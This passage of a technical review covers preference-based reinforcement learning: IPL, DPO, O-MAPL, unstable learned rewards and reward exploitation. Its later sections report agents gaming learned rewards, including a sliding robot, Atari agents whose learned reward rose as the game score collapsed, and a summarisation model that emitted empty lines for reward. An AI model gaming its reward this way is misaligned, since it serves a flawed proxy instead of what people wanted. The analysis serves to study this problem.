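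In the first row, a robot that is down would choose to rest, because pushing is only worthwhile if it keeps pushing afterwards. IPL therefore alternates between two updates. The first fits Q to the comparisons while V stays fixed. The second uses the update from an existing reinforcement learning algorithm to move V towards the value of a better policy. If the robot repeatedly switches to the better action in each state, and the learner refits Q to the same rewards each time, the policy moves from the first row to the second and then to the third, which is optimal.

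Most of Hejna and Sadigh's experiments use *implicit Q-learning* (IQL), an offline algorithm. IQL trains a separate network for V on the recorded actions, with a larger penalty if V is below an action's Q-value than if it is above. In the locomotion and manipulation benchmarks, these penalties had weights of 0.7 and 0.3. With those weights, if half of the recorded actions in the up state were pushes worth 10 and half were rests worth 7.2, V would settle at 9.16, between the average of 8.6 and the maximum of 10. IQL then trains the policy to imitate the recorded actions, giving more weight to those whose Q-value is higher than V. It never estimates the value of an action missing from the recordings.

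### Why IPL needs a regulariser

Adding 10 to every Q-value in the two-state example also adds 10 to V, so every implicit reward rises by 1. This doesn't affect comparisons between clips of equal length, so the implicit rewards and Q-values can keep rising indefinitely as the policy improves. Hejna and Sadigh prevent this by adding a penalty to the loss, λ times the average squared implicit reward. The squares of the rewards 0, −1, 0 and 1 add up to 2. Adding 1 to each reward raises that sum to 6, so the penalty favours the original rewards.

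The penalty also limits the gaps between rewards. Suppose the only data is one comparison between two single steps. Without a penalty, the loss keeps falling as the gap between their rewards grows. With a penalty of half the sum of the squared rewards, the rewards settle at about 0.34 and −0.34, and the model predicts the observed choice with a probability of 66%. The penalty therefore affects both the constant and the model's confidence. It tends to centre the rewards near zero, which is a convention rather than something the person expressed. This centring could matter in tasks where a fall ends the episode.

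The penalty also carries values backwards from later states to earlier ones, even in recordings that nobody has compared. This happens because the squared implicit reward of a step, (Q(s, a) − γV(s′))², is the error an ordinary critic would minimise if the reward were zero. This effect may partly explain why IPL works so badly without the penalty.

When Hejna and Sadigh set λ to zero, the score on one set of recordings of a hopping robot fell from 73.57 to 10.41. The average across all eight benchmark datasets fell from about 79 to 38. The exact value of λ often mattered little, but they used 0.5 for walking and hopping and 4 for manipulating objects.

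### What the convergence theorem covers

Hejna and Sadigh prove that IPL converges to the optimal policy for the reward function

$$r^* = \arg\min_r \big[ \mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}(r) + \lambda \psi(r) \big]$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}$ is the cross-entropy loss on the comparisons and ψ is the regulariser. The theorem requires a reinforcement learning algorithm that would find the optimal policy for a known reward. The regularised loss also has to be strictly convex, so that it has only one minimum.

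The proof follows from the one-to-one correspondence. For a fixed policy, searching over Q-functions is the same as searching over reward functions, so the learner finds r*. After the policy improves, the learner fits Q again and finds the same r*, but the Q-values are now at least as high as before. They keep rising until they reach the optimal values for r*, as in the three rows of the table above. The final policy is therefore optimal for r*, but r* may still differ from the reward the person has in mind, because the comparisons are limited and the penalty shrinks the rewards.

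The proof also assumes a table with a separate entry for each state-action pair. The loss is then a logistic regression with a squared penalty, whose matrix of second derivatives is

$$X^\top D X + \lambda I$$

where X describes the comparisons and D is a diagonal matrix of positive weights. The term λI makes the loss curve upwards in every direction, including those the comparisons leave undetermined, but only if the penalty covers every state-action pair. The implementation averages the penalty over recorded steps. For actions outside the recordings, there is neither a comparison nor a penalty, so only the neural network's generalisation determines their Q-values. IQL limits the damage by imitating recorded actions. An online algorithm such as SAC computes V from actions the policy proposes, which may not be in the replay buffer yet, so the gap between the proof and the implementation is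 probably more serious there.

The proof also assumes that the learner finishes fitting Q before each policy improvement. In the benchmark experiments, each update used a batch of only eight comparisons, and the value network and policy changed after every update. The reward therefore changed throughout training instead of returning to the same r* in each round.

### When actions have uncertain outcomes

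The implicit reward uses the average value of all possible next states, but a recorded step contains only the state that occurred. If an action has a predictable outcome, this makes no difference. Otherwise, an implicit reward calculated from the recorded state depends on chance.

*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) derives a bias in inverse reinforcement learning methods that minimise a squared Bellman error. With one sampled next state, the expected squared error is too large by γ² times the variance of V(s′), and more data doesn't remove this extra term. If V is calculated from Q, the learner can reduce the error by making the values of different next states artificially similar. Two independent samples of the next state would solve the problem, but recordings don't contain them.

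IPL's penalty is also a squared error, but V stays fixed while Q changes, so the extra term doesn't affect the gradient for Q. In the preference loss, averaging over next states doesn't cancel the noise, because the logistic function isn't linear. The lecture note doesn't cover comparisons, so the following is a calculation from IPL's formulas, not a published result.

The gamble from earlier leads to a good state worth 1 in 10% of cases and to a bad state worth −1 in the rest. With γ = 0.9, the correct Q-value of gambling is 0.9 × (0.1 − 0.9) = −0.72, and its correct reward is 0. Suppose each clip shows the gamble and then the outcome.

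| Clip | Implicit reward of the gamble | Reward of the outcome | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lucky | −0.72 − 0.9 = −1.62 | 1 | −0.62 |
| Unlucky | −0.72 + 0.9 = 0.18 | −1 | −0.82 |

The true totals are 1 and −1, so a person who follows the Bradley-Terry model prefers the lucky clip 88% of the time. The correct Q-function predicts only 55%, because subtracting the value of the recorded next state cancels most of the difference between the outcomes. If we ignore the regulariser, the learner would have to make the values of the good and bad states differ by 20 instead of 2 to predict 88%. Even with unlimited comparisons, the correct Q-function doesn't minimise this loss.

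A separate reward network doesn't have this problem, because it can score a clip without using the value of any next state. IPL could avoid the problem with a learned model of the environment that estimates the average value over next states, but this would require training another network. The published experiments would be unlikely to reveal the problem, because the simulated robots move almost deterministically.

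### From IQ-Learn to IPL

The technique comes from imitation learning. Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, replaced the repeated planning of maximum-entropy IRL with a search over Q-functions. In their setting, the best policy takes each action with probability proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)}$, and V has a closed form:

$$V(s) = \log \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}$$

A Q-function determines both a policy and a reward. IQ-Learn increases the implicit reward of the demonstrator's steps and decreases the value of the starting states. That value measures how well the best policy could do under the same reward. With one demonstration of a simulated humanoid, IQ-Learn scored 5,227, compared with 5,313 for the demonstrator and 233 for GAIL, an earlier method that trains a policy against a classifier. On a hopping robot, the implicit rewards correlated with the true ones at 0.99.

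IPL keeps the inverse Bellman operator but replaces the demonstrations with comparisons, which can distinguish between more Q-functions. If we add 5 to both Q-values in the up state of the two-state robot, pushing is still the better action in both states. As the lecture note explains, this kind of change leaves the demonstrator's behaviour the same, so no number of demonstrations can reveal it. But the total for the clip in which the robot gets up falls from 0 to −4, while the total for the clip in which it lies down rises from 0 to 5. Under the model, almost nobody would now pick the first clip, so a single answer that picks it makes the changed Q-function very unlikely.

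Garg and colleagues acknowledge that their implicit rewards depend on the environment's dynamics, which makes them hard to reuse in other environments. The same applies to IPL. A reward network can score a step on a new robot immediately, though the score may be wrong. Calculating an implicit reward for that step requires predicting the next state, and V still estimates the old robot's future rewards.

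### Direct preference optimisation as the one-step case

If a task ends after one action, there is no next state, so the reward equals the Q-value. A language model's task has this form if we treat the prompt as the state and the entire response as one action. Hejna and Sadigh show that in this case IPL becomes direct preference optimisation (DPO), which other researchers developed at about the same time.

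The derivation starts from an agent that pays a penalty, weighted by α, for departing from a reference policy μ. Its best policy is

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\mu(a \mid s)\, e^{Q(s,a)/\alpha}}{Z(s)}$$

where Z(s) makes the probabilities sum to 1. Solving for the Q-value gives

$$Q(s,a) = \alpha \log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\mu(a \mid s)} + \alpha \log Z(s)$$

In a comparison of two responses to the same prompt, the last term is the same for both and cancels. The predicted probability that a person prefers the first response is the logistic function of

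$$\alpha \log \frac{\pi(a_1 \mid s)}{\mu(a_1 \mid s)} - \alpha \log \frac{\pi(a_2 \mid s)}{\mu(a_2 \mid s)}$$

The Q-function no longer appears, so DPO can fit the policy directly to the comparisons. Suppose the reference model gives two responses the same probability, and the trained model doubles the first probability and halves the second. With α = 1, the difference between the two log probability ratios is 2 log 2, or about 1.39, so the first response has an 80% predicted chance of being preferred.

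The one-step case avoids most of IPL's difficulties. There is no next state to sample and no V to update, and adding a constant to the value of every response to a prompt doesn't change the policy. But both options have to start from the same state. If two clips start in different states or last several steps, Z doesn't cancel and the learner needs a value function.

### Several agents

Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2025), in *O-MAPL*, extended the method to teams of agents that share one reward. A joint Q-function quickly becomes unmanageable. Five agents with ten actions each have 100,000 joint actions in every state. O-MAPL instead gives each agent its own small Q-function and V-function, and a mixing network combines them into totals for the team:

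$$Q_{\text{tot}} = \mathcal{M}_w[q_1, \dots, q_n], \qquad V_{\text{tot}} = \mathcal{M}_w[v_1, \dots, v_n]$$

The inverse Bellman operator turns these totals into an implicit team reward, which is used in the Bradley-Terry model as before. Training uses information about the whole team, but after training each agent acts on its own observations. *Inverse Factorized Q-Learning for Cooperative Multi-agent Imitation Learning* (2023) had already extended IQ-Learn to multiple agents for learning from demonstrations.

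The mixing network in O-MAPL is a weighted sum. Bui and colleagues argue that this keeps the training problem convex, whereas a two-layer network would make it non-convex and tends to overfit when data are limited. Their regulariser adds x − x²/2, where x is the implicit reward, to an objective that the learner maximises. This expression is largest at x = 1, so it pulls rewards towards 1, while IPL's penalty pulls them towards 0.

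Bui and colleagues report that O-MAPL consistently outperformed existing methods on two sets of simulated tasks, one in which teams play a strategy game and one in which several agents control parts of a robot. Simple rules or a language model supplied the preference labels, so the results don't show how well the method works with human judgements. O-MAPL also learns from a fixed dataset rather than collecting new data during training.

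### How well IPL works offline

Hejna and Sadigh tested IPL on eight datasets with human comparisons that other researchers had collected. Four contain recordings of a one-legged hopper or a two-legged walker, and four of a robot arm lifting a cube or moving a can. Each dataset has 100 or 500 comparisons. The baseline fits an ordinary reward network first and then trains the same offline algorithm, IQL, on its output. Both methods also train on random sections of the labelled clips, which gives them more varied data. The scores are averages over five random seeds at the end of training, with standard deviations:

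| Dataset | Separate reward network | IPL | IPL without regulariser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium-replay | 70.2 ± 35.0 | 73.6 ± 6.7 | 10.4 ± 2.3 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 103.0 ± 5.6 | 74.5 ± 10.1 | 52.8 ± 7.5 |
| Walker, medium-replay | 68.8 ± 5.6 | 59.9 ± 5.1 | 4.9 ± 1.5 |
| Walker, medium-expert | 109.1 ± 1.3 | 108.5 ± 0.6 | 58.8 ± 15.8 |
| Lift, skilled operators | 98.8 ± 2.3 | 97.6 ± 2.9 | 85.2 ± 7.7 |
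| Lift, mixed operators | 90.0 ± 4.5 | 87.2 ± 5.3 | 52.6 ± 10.1 |
| Can, skilled operators | 76.4 ± 3.7 | 74.8 ± 2.4 | 25.4 ± 5.3 |
| Can, mixed operators | 53.6 ± 7.9 | 57.6 ± 5.0 | 13.8 ± 5.7 |

Hejna and Sadigh describe IPL as equal to or better than the reward network on six of the eight datasets, but on four of those six, IPL's average score is slightly lower, though nearly tied. On the other two datasets, IPL scores clearly lower, by 28 and 9 points. Overall, its scores are about as good as those published for Preference Transformer, which uses a much larger reward network.

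They also emphasise that IPL is more consistent. The average standard deviation is 4.8 for IPL and 8.23 for their reward network. But almost all of the difference comes from the first dataset, where the reward network's standard deviation is 35. Without that dataset, the averages are about 4.5 and 4.4. Gao and colleagues also didn't find IPL more consistent when they ran it on the hopper and walker datasets with their own code. IPL's standard deviation on the first dataset was 20.3 instead of 6.7, and it scored lower than their reward network on three of the four datasets. They may have calculated the standard deviations differently, and they found that choices such as how to normalise rewards had a large effect on performance.

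IPL uses less memory, with 278,537 parameters against 348,426 for the baseline and over 2.9 million for Preference Transformer. Leaving out the reward network saves only 20% of the baseline's parameters, but the saving can matter more when networks are very small. In a test with about 14,000 parameters per method and 4,000 artificial comparisons, IPL opened a drawer in 95.5% of trials, while the method with a reward network succeeded in 18.4%. On the easier task of pressing a button, the method with a reward network did slightly better, at 99.0% against 95.8% for IPL.

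With networks of normal size and artificial labels, the two methods were about equal. Hejna and Sadigh tested them on five robot-arm tasks, each with 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 comparisons, and IPL had the higher average in 11 of the 20 cases. Four of those 11 were on an assembly task where neither method succeeded more than 6% of the time.

IPL did worse on harder navigation tasks. *Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning via Aligned Experience Estimation* reports results for a four-legged robot that has to walk through mazes. IPL scored 16.7 on average, an ordinary reward network 20.2, and Preference Transformer 49.4. In the hardest maze, IPL scored zero. Part of the gap may be because Preference Transformer can use the rest of a clip when it scores a step, while IPL and the ordinary reward network use only the step's state and action. In general, leaving out the reward network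 doesn't seem to hurt performance much, but these results don't show that it helps either.

### The online experiment

The derivation doesn't depend on offline data. When used online, IPL has the practical advantage of not needing PEBBLE's relabelling, because it calculates rewards from the current Q-function as needed instead of storing them. But it has no group of reward networks whose disagreement could help to choose the next comparison.

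Hejna and Sadigh tested IPL online by combining it with PEBBLE on two robot-arm tasks that they describe as among the most difficult in the MetaWorld benchmark. A program gave feedback every 5,000 steps, for a total of 20,000 comparisons, which would have taken a person 17 to 28 hours at three to five seconds each. They ran each method with three seeds and reported the results only as learning curves.

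They point out that IPL varied much less between runs, especially on the drawer task, but three runs are too few to measure that variation well. If the scores were normally distributed, a 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation would range from about half to six times the estimate. The experiment shows that IPL can run inside an online training loop, but it is weak evidence that the combination is more stable than PEBBLE. It also doesn't test IPL with human answers or with the few hundred comparisons people can realistically provide.

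## Why does a reward that changes during training make learning unstable?

Online preference learning is a loop in which new comparisons change the reward, the new reward changes the Q-function and the policy, and the new policy produces different clips to compare. This loop lets people correct the reward in states the agent has just reached. Without it, a reward fitted to early behaviour can fail once the agent behaves differently, as Christiano and colleagues found with the endless Pong rallies. But it also means the agent never trains on one reward function for long. In *Online Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-augmented Feedback from Large Language Model* (2024), the system collects 20 comparisons every 5,000 steps, so a run of 500,000 steps can go through 100 versions of the reward.

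Most reinforcement learning algorithms assume that the reward function is fixed. When it changes, the replay buffer may still contain rewards from earlier versions, the critic's values may still reflect those rewards, and the size of the rewards may drift even if their order stays the same. Relabelling the buffer with the current reward function, as PEBBLE does, solves only the first of these problems.

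### How long the critic takes to catch up

Suppose a robot walks bent double and the reward network gives every step a reward of 1.0. With γ = 0.99, the correct value of this gait is 1.0/(1 − 0.99) = 100. After the network is refitted to more comparisons, it gives each step 0.2, so the correct value falls to 20. Relabelling immediately changes every stored 1.0 to 0.2, but the critic still outputs 100.

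The critic learns partly from its own estimates, so it can only correct itself gradually. In a full backup, it replaces the value of every state with the reward plus 0.99 times its current value for the next state. The first backup gives 0.2 + 0.99 × 100 = 99.2. After n backups, the value is

$$V_n = 20 + 80 \times 0.99^n$$

It takes 69 backups to get halfway to the correct value and about 436 to come within 1 of it. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, 42 backups would shrink the error by the same proportion as those 436.

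SAC would be even slower, because its targets come from a slowly updated copy of the critic. In the 2024 settings above, this copy moves 0.5% of the way towards the critic after every second update. Even if the critic always fitted its targets perfectly, it would need about 175,000 updates to come within 1 of the correct value. With one update per step, it would close only about 12% of the gap before the next comparisons arrived. This is an extreme case, because 20 new answers probably won't change the reward of every state this much.

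The critic's error matters only when it differs between actions, because an equal error for every action would leave the best action unchanged. Errors differ when a refit changes some rewards more than others. Suppose the robot chooses a gait at the start of each episode, and walking upright earns 0.5 per step both before and after the refit. Upright walking is worth 50, so it is now the better choice, but the critic's estimate for the bent gait stays higher until the 98th backup. Until then, the robot keeps walking bent double, and people keep seeing clips of a gait they have already rejected.

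### On-policy and off-policy training

On-policy algorithms such as PPO discard their data after each round of updates, so they don't train on old rewards. Lee and colleagues describe PPO as more robust to changing rewards than SAC, because SAC reuses past experience. The 2017 system used on-policy algorithms for this reason.

PPO's value function also goes out of date, but this does less damage. PPO scores an action by its *advantage*, which is the return after that action minus V(s), the estimated value of the state. If V(s) is too high by 80, the advantage of every action in that state is too low by 80, so their order doesn't change. When PPO uses complete observed returns, this error makes learning noisier but doesn't bias it towards any action. In practice, PPO usually replaces the later part of the return with value estimates, so some bias remains.

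On-policy algorithms, however, need much more fresh experience. PEBBLE outperformed Preference PPO in most of the B-Pref tests, so reusing relabelled data seems to help more than PPO's robustness does, at least on those simulated tasks. *PRIMT* (2025) and *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) still take PEBBLE's approach and relabel the whole buffer after every reward update.

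Relabelling doesn't update the critic, its slowly updated copy or the policy. The new labels are also only as accurate as the current reward network. If that network trains only on recent comparisons, as Christiano and colleagues' networks did on Atari, its rewards for the oldest behaviour in the buffer may become less accurate over time.

Much of the later work on online methods concerns the comparisons. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) lists one method that chooses queries to suit the current policy, another that explores poorly sampled regions near that policy, and others that handle noisy answers or ties. These methods can give the reward network more useful data, but they don't directly address the problem of a critic whose estimates still reflect an earlier reward.

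### When the scale of the rewards drifts

Doubling every reward doesn't change which trajectory is best, but it doubles every Q-value. The reward scale can drift upwards in preference learning because the network can keep lowering its cross-entropy loss by predicting the recorded choices more confidently, which requires larger differences in reward.

The reward's scale also affects how much SAC explores. For a given Q-function, SAC's ideal policy picks actions with probability proportional to $e^{Q/\alpha}$. If α is 0.1 and two actions differ in value by 0.1, the policy picks the better one 73% of the time. If all the rewards double, this rises to 88%, even though the preferences are the same. Some versions of SAC adjust α automatically, which counteracts the effect.

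*Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which an agent learns to choose experiments and its rewards shrink during training. The paper models the reward as f(t) × g(a), where g(a) measures how good an action is and f(t) shrinks over time. The ranking of actions never changes, but rewards shrank by a factor of about 500 between early and late training, so a critic trained early is later wrong by the same factor. The paper therefore uses direct preference optimisation, which has no critic and uses only which action was better. This argument assumes that the labels always favour the higher reward. If people chose according to the Bradley-Terry model, their answers would also become more random as rewards shrank.

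### Why IPL's reward keeps moving

IPL has no stored rewards that can go out of date, but its reward changes whenever Q or V changes, even when no new preferences are collected. Hejna and Sadigh call this a core limitation. They write that the implicit reward and the policy both change during training, which sometimes makes learning less stable than with a fixed reward. They suggest future work on better ways to combine preference fitting with policy improvement.

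In the walking robot example, Q and V are both 100, so the implicit reward is 100 − 0.99 × 100 = 1.0. Suppose new comparisons, together with the regulariser, lower the target reward to 0.2. While V stays at 100, IPL lowers Q to 99.2, which gives an implicit reward of 0.2. But V then moves to 99.2 as well, which raises the implicit reward back up to 99.2 − 0.99 × 99.2 = 0.992.

IPL has to lower Q again in the next round, and the values follow the same sequence as the critic's backups, so they also take about 436 rounds to come within 1 of 20. A separate reward network could output 0.2 from the start, and only the critic would lag behind. This is a calculation from IPL's formulas, not a published result, and assumes that each round fits Q completely.

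Hejna and Sadigh's offline results also show some instability within runs, with IPL's performance often peaking before the end of training. On the hopper medium-replay dataset, IPL finished with a score of 73.57, but they say it would have beaten Preference Transformer's 84.54 if training had stopped early. They suspect this happens because one Q-function has to fit the preferences and find the best policy at the same time.

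Stopping training at the peak usually isn't possible, because finding the peak requires the true score. Hejna and Sadigh reported the highest point of each average learning curve for their five robot-arm tasks, so those results would not show any later decline in either method.

### Does learning in one stage make training more stable?

Bui and colleagues argue that O-MAPL is more stable because it learns the reward and the policy together, which reduces the errors that pass from one stage to the next. Hejna and Sadigh make a similar argument for IPL. But one-stage learning can't remove all of these errors. With γ = 0.99, if a reward network is off by the same 0.05 at every step, Q-values computed exactly from its rewards are off by 5. The Bellman equation also connects IPL's implicit reward to its Q-function, so an implicit reward that is off by the same 0.05 everywhere comes with Q-values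 that are off by 5.

One-stage learning removes the extra error from fitting a critic to the reward network's output, but it doesn't reduce errors caused by having too few comparisons.

The O-MAPL experiments provide some evidence that learning in one stage gives better policies. Bui and colleagues tested a simple one-stage method that adds the agents' values with equal weights. With rule-based labels, it won more often than their two-stage baseline on 18 of 19 strategy-game tasks. On one of these, it won 93.9% of games, while the baseline won 49.0%. O-MAPL itself scored higher than the two-stage baseline on all three simulated robots, but its scores varied more on two of them. On the hopper, for example, it scored 1,114 ± 154, compared with 890 ± 89 for the baseline. These results concern final performance, so they don't establish that training was more stable.

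The lower variance that Hejna and Sadigh report is in final scores across seeds, while the limitation they describe concerns changes within a run. If five runs all climb to 85 and then fall to 74, their final scores have no variance, but every run is unstable. The two statements can therefore both be true. However, most of IPL's advantage in variance came from a single dataset.

A fair test would give both methods the same preference comparisons, reinforcement learning algorithm and number of updates. It would run each method with perhaps 20 seeds and record how far each run falls from its best score and how much the final scores differ. It should also include a version that keeps the separate reward network but updates it as often as the critic. If this version were as unstable as IPL, the frequent reward changes would be the likely cause. If it were stable, the problem would more likely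 come from calculating the reward from Q and V. Measuring how far each critic is from the exact values for its own reward could also test the claim about error propagation.

### Slowing down the reward

One remedy is to give the agent more time between reward updates. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* collects feedback often at first and less often later, so that the agent can adapt to each new reward. In the B-Pref tests, asking more questions early or late made little difference to performance with a perfect teacher, which suggests that the benefit may be small.

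*Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (2021) freezes the reward partway through training. The critic then has time to fit its value estimates to a fixed reward, but people can no longer correct that reward.

The clearest measurements come from a different kind of changing reward. Keddouri, Houhou and colleagues (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Stabilisation of LLM-Augmented Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, had a language model turn an operator's instructions into five weights, for goals such as avoiding collisions. The weights determined a potential-shaping reward on top of the ordinary one. In one version, the weights could change after every episode. Another smoothed the changes by combining 20% of the new weights with 80% of the old ones, and a third kept the weights fixed for long phases. The table gives success rates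 in percent over five seeds:

| Extra reward | Covering landmarks | Foraging | StarCraft battle |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.4 ± 5.4 | 0.1 ± 0.2 | 98.8 ± 0.5 |
| Can change every episode | 15.2 ± 3.0 | 95.0 ± 2.4 | 96.4 ± 4.3 |
| Smoothed changes | 86.7 ± 2.7 | 95.9 | 99.9 |
| Fixed within phases | 84.1 ± 4.6 | over 94 | 99.8 |

On the landmark task, the extra reward produced a large gain when it changed slowly, but performance collapsed when it changed rapidly. The extra reward was only about 5% as large as the ordinary one, so its size alone doesn't explain the collapse. On the foraging task, even a rapidly changing extra reward helped, because the agents almost never succeeded without one.

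Keddouri and colleagues attribute the collapse partly to old rewards in the buffer, which held 5,000 episodes. But they didn't relabel the buffer in any version, so the experiment can't separate the effect of old rewards from that of the critic's lag. They also repeated the landmark task with a simpler algorithm that adds up the agents' values. With weights that could change every episode, it succeeded 75.2% of the time, compared with 80.0% without the extra reward. The setup was otherwise the same, so old rewards in the buffer aren't enough to cause a collapse on their own.

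The results also varied with the amount of smoothing. On the landmark task, the final success rate was 42% when using 10% of the new weights, 86% with 20% and 57.5% with 30%. Each setting was run only once, so chance may explain much of this pattern.

Preference learning could use the same idea by averaging the new reward network's predictions with the old network's. The reward would then change more gradually, but the agent would spend longer training on a reward with errors that people had already corrected.

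### Normalisation, ensembles and regularisation

Normalisation keeps rewards on a consistent scale. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) uses a running average to give rewards a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, because the best learning rate depends on the scale of the rewards. *Preference Transformer* (2023) also normalises its learned reward to make offline training more stable.

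*Aligning Language Models for Icelandic Legal Text Summarization* (2025) reports that PPO training was highly unstable at first, and the language model learned to earn high rewards by writing empty lines and random characters. Normalising the rewards to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 at the start of training made it much more stable. But the reward model was trained beforehand, so this result is evidence that controlling a reward's scale helps, but not that it helps when the reward keeps changing.

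Running normalisation can change the reward even when the reward network stays the same. If the robot's average reward rises from 0 to 1.0 and the standard deviation stays at 1, the normalised reward for a step worth 1.0 falls from 1 to 0, which leaves the critic out of date.

The 2024 system described at the start of this section limits the reward's scale directly by passing the output of each of its three reward networks through a function that keeps it between −1 and 1. With γ = 0.99, the correct Q-values can't exceed 100, excluding SAC's bonus for varied actions. Averaging three networks would also reduce independent random errors by about 42%, but networks trained on the same comparisons will share some of their errors.

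*Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024) measures how much the predicted reward for each transition in the buffer varies across reward updates during online training, using ten seeds on two walking tasks. Its method, REED, trains the reward network to represent how the environment works as well as to predict preferences. REED's rewards changed less than those of the ordinary networks when there were few comparisons, but there was little difference with 500 or more.

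The paper suggests that REED's policies perform better partly because its rewards are steadier. This is plausible, but its rewards may also be more accurate, which would help even if stability didn't matter. Stability alone isn't enough, since an agent couldn't learn which behavior is preferred from a network that gave every step the same reward.

Regularisation has a much larger measured effect in IPL, where removing it cut the average score by about half. But the late declines occurred even with the regulariser in place.

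### Resetting the critic

Resetting the critic removes its old values, but also anything useful it has learned. In the walking example, a new critic that outputs 0 would be wrong by 20 instead of 80 and would need about 298 backups instead of 436. If the reward had fallen only from 1.0 to 0.8, the old critic would be wrong by 20 and the new one by 80, so resetting would increase the error.

Resets can also help with *primacy bias*, the tendency of networks to learn poorly from new data because of their early training. *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found that resetting the critic was slightly more important than resetting the policy, and that even a single reset sometimes helped. *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that researchers now focus less on early overfitting and more on measurable changes, such as units that stop responding and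 weights that grow too large.

It is less clear how carefully resets need tuning. The 2022 paper describes them as robust to most design choices, but *Revisiting Plasticity in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found that the benefit depended strongly on how often resets happened. Neither paper studied rewards learned from comparisons. In the closest test in preference learning, Merk and colleagues restarted reward networks instead of the critic, which helped their drone but not their two-legged walker.

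Training the existing critic for longer after each refit would avoid discarding what it has learned, but too many updates on a small buffer can make it overfit to early experience. In many networks, larger weights also make each update less effective. In *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025) propose helping a network learn from new data by rescaling its weights to their original size and temporarily raising the learning rate. They report better generalisation in several settings, including reinforcement learning, but the learning rate must then fall so that the network can make fine adjustments.

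*Dual-Force* (2025), which trains agents offline to behave in diverse ways, gives the value function a description of the current reward as an extra input. An encoder trained beforehand on many artificial reward functions produces this description from a sample of states and their rewards. When the reward changes, the description changes too, so the value function can adjust its output before any further training. In preference learning, this would help only if the value function had already learned from similar rewards.

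## What happens when the agent exploits errors in the learned reward?

Even if the critic keeps up with every change in the learned reward, the reward itself can be wrong. Training can then lead to *reward exploitation*, which is behaviour that scores highly under the learned reward but isn't what the person wanted. This can happen even when the reward network makes few errors, because training moves the policy towards whatever behaviour the network rates highest, which often includes the behaviour it overrates most.

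Suppose 1,000 behaviours are equally good, and the network's errors in scoring them are random with a standard deviation of 1. The average error is about zero, but the top-rated behaviour's score is typically about 3.2 too high. This error is harmless here because every behaviour is equally good. Errors do harm when the network badly overrates a bad behaviour, which is most likely when nobody has compared that behaviour with others.

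### A reward that ranks 99% of pairs correctly

Suppose a person's true rewards for clips of a walking robot are spread evenly from 0 for standing still to 10 for a fast, upright walk. In 0.5% of the clips, the robot throws itself forward and slides on its chest, which the person rates at −5. The reward network has learned to reward fast chest movement, so it gives these clips 12. It scores all the other clips correctly.

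About 1% of random pairs (1 − 0.995²) include at least one slide, so the network ranks 99% of pairs correctly. But the policy that maximises the learned reward slides constantly. Each of its clips is worth 12 under the learned reward but −5 to the person, while the average clip in the original data was worth about 5.

If slides made up only 0.05% of the clips, the network would rank 99.9% of pairs correctly, but the final policy would be just as bad. The mistake would also be less likely to show up in the labels, because about two of 200 random comparisons would include a slide in the first case, and most likely none would in the second.

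### From low error to low regret

To relate a policy's regret (its shortfall in true reward compared with the best policy) to the network's error, let D(x) be the share of clip x in the data used for comparisons, and let π(x) be its share in the behaviour of policy π. The network's average error on the data is

$$\varepsilon = \sum_x D(x)\,|\hat r(x) - r(x)|$$

The average error on the policy's own behaviour uses π(x) in place of D(x), so it can be larger, but only by a limited factor:

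$$\sum_x \pi(x)\,|\hat r(x) - r(x)| \;\le\; C_\pi\,\varepsilon, \qquad C_\pi = \max_x \frac{\pi(x)}{D(x)}$$

The factor $C_\pi$ is large if the policy often does something that was rare in the data. Now let π* be the best policy under the true reward and $\hat\pi$ the best policy under the learned one. The network can underrate π* by at most $C_{\pi^*}\varepsilon$ and overrate $\hat\pi$ by at most $C_{\hat\pi}\varepsilon$. Since $\hat\pi$ scores at least as high as π* under the learned reward, its regret is at most

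$$(C_{\pi^*} + C_{\hat\pi})\,\varepsilon$$

(Comparisons leave an additive constant open, but it cancels when we subtract one policy's average from another's.)

In the example, slides make up one in 200 clips in the data, and the network overrates each slide by 17, so the network's average error on the data is 0.005 × 17 = 0.085. The sliding policy slides in every clip, so its factor is 200, and 200 × 0.085 = 17, the full error on a slide. The policy's regret is 15, the difference between a reward of 10 for the best walk and −5 for the slide.

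A small enough error therefore guarantees a small regret, as long as every behaviour appears in the data. But if the rarest behaviour makes up one clip in 10,000, both factors could be as high as 10,000, and guaranteeing a regret below 1 would require an average error below 0.00005. If a behaviour never appears, the bound gives no guarantee. The bound describes the worst case, and a network that generalises well can do much better.

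### Frozen rewards and a one-legged walk

The endless Pong rallies are an example of this shift in behaviour. Christiano and colleagues used about 5,500 simulated labels both for these agents and for agents that received labels throughout training, so the timing of the labels is the likely cause. An untrained agent loses most of its points, so the network probably learns a lot from early clips about losing points and little about winning them.

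*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* tests exploitation more directly. The experimenters trained agents on nine games with up to 6,800 comparisons, collected throughout training. They then froze the reward network from the most successful run on each game and used it to train a new agent from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than agents whose reward was still changing, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In those three games, the learned reward rose dramatically while the game score collapsed.

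These networks had already been trained on comparisons of skilled play, so poor early data can't be the whole explanation. The comparisons covered the first agent's behavior as it learned to play well, but the second agent behaved differently as it learned. When people or programs label clips during training, they can penalize a loophole as soon as the agent starts to use it. The experimenters found persistent exploitation only with frozen rewards. During online training, however, performance sometimes dropped temporarily as the learned reward rose, especially when the labels were noisy.

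The runs with human labels make this finding a little less reassuring. The annotators preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in particular directions. This created what the paper calls "reward pits", in which the agent kept repeating something useless even though people were still giving feedback. The network learned the preferences in the labels, but those preferences were a poor guide to the game, so more labels of the same kind wouldn't have helped.

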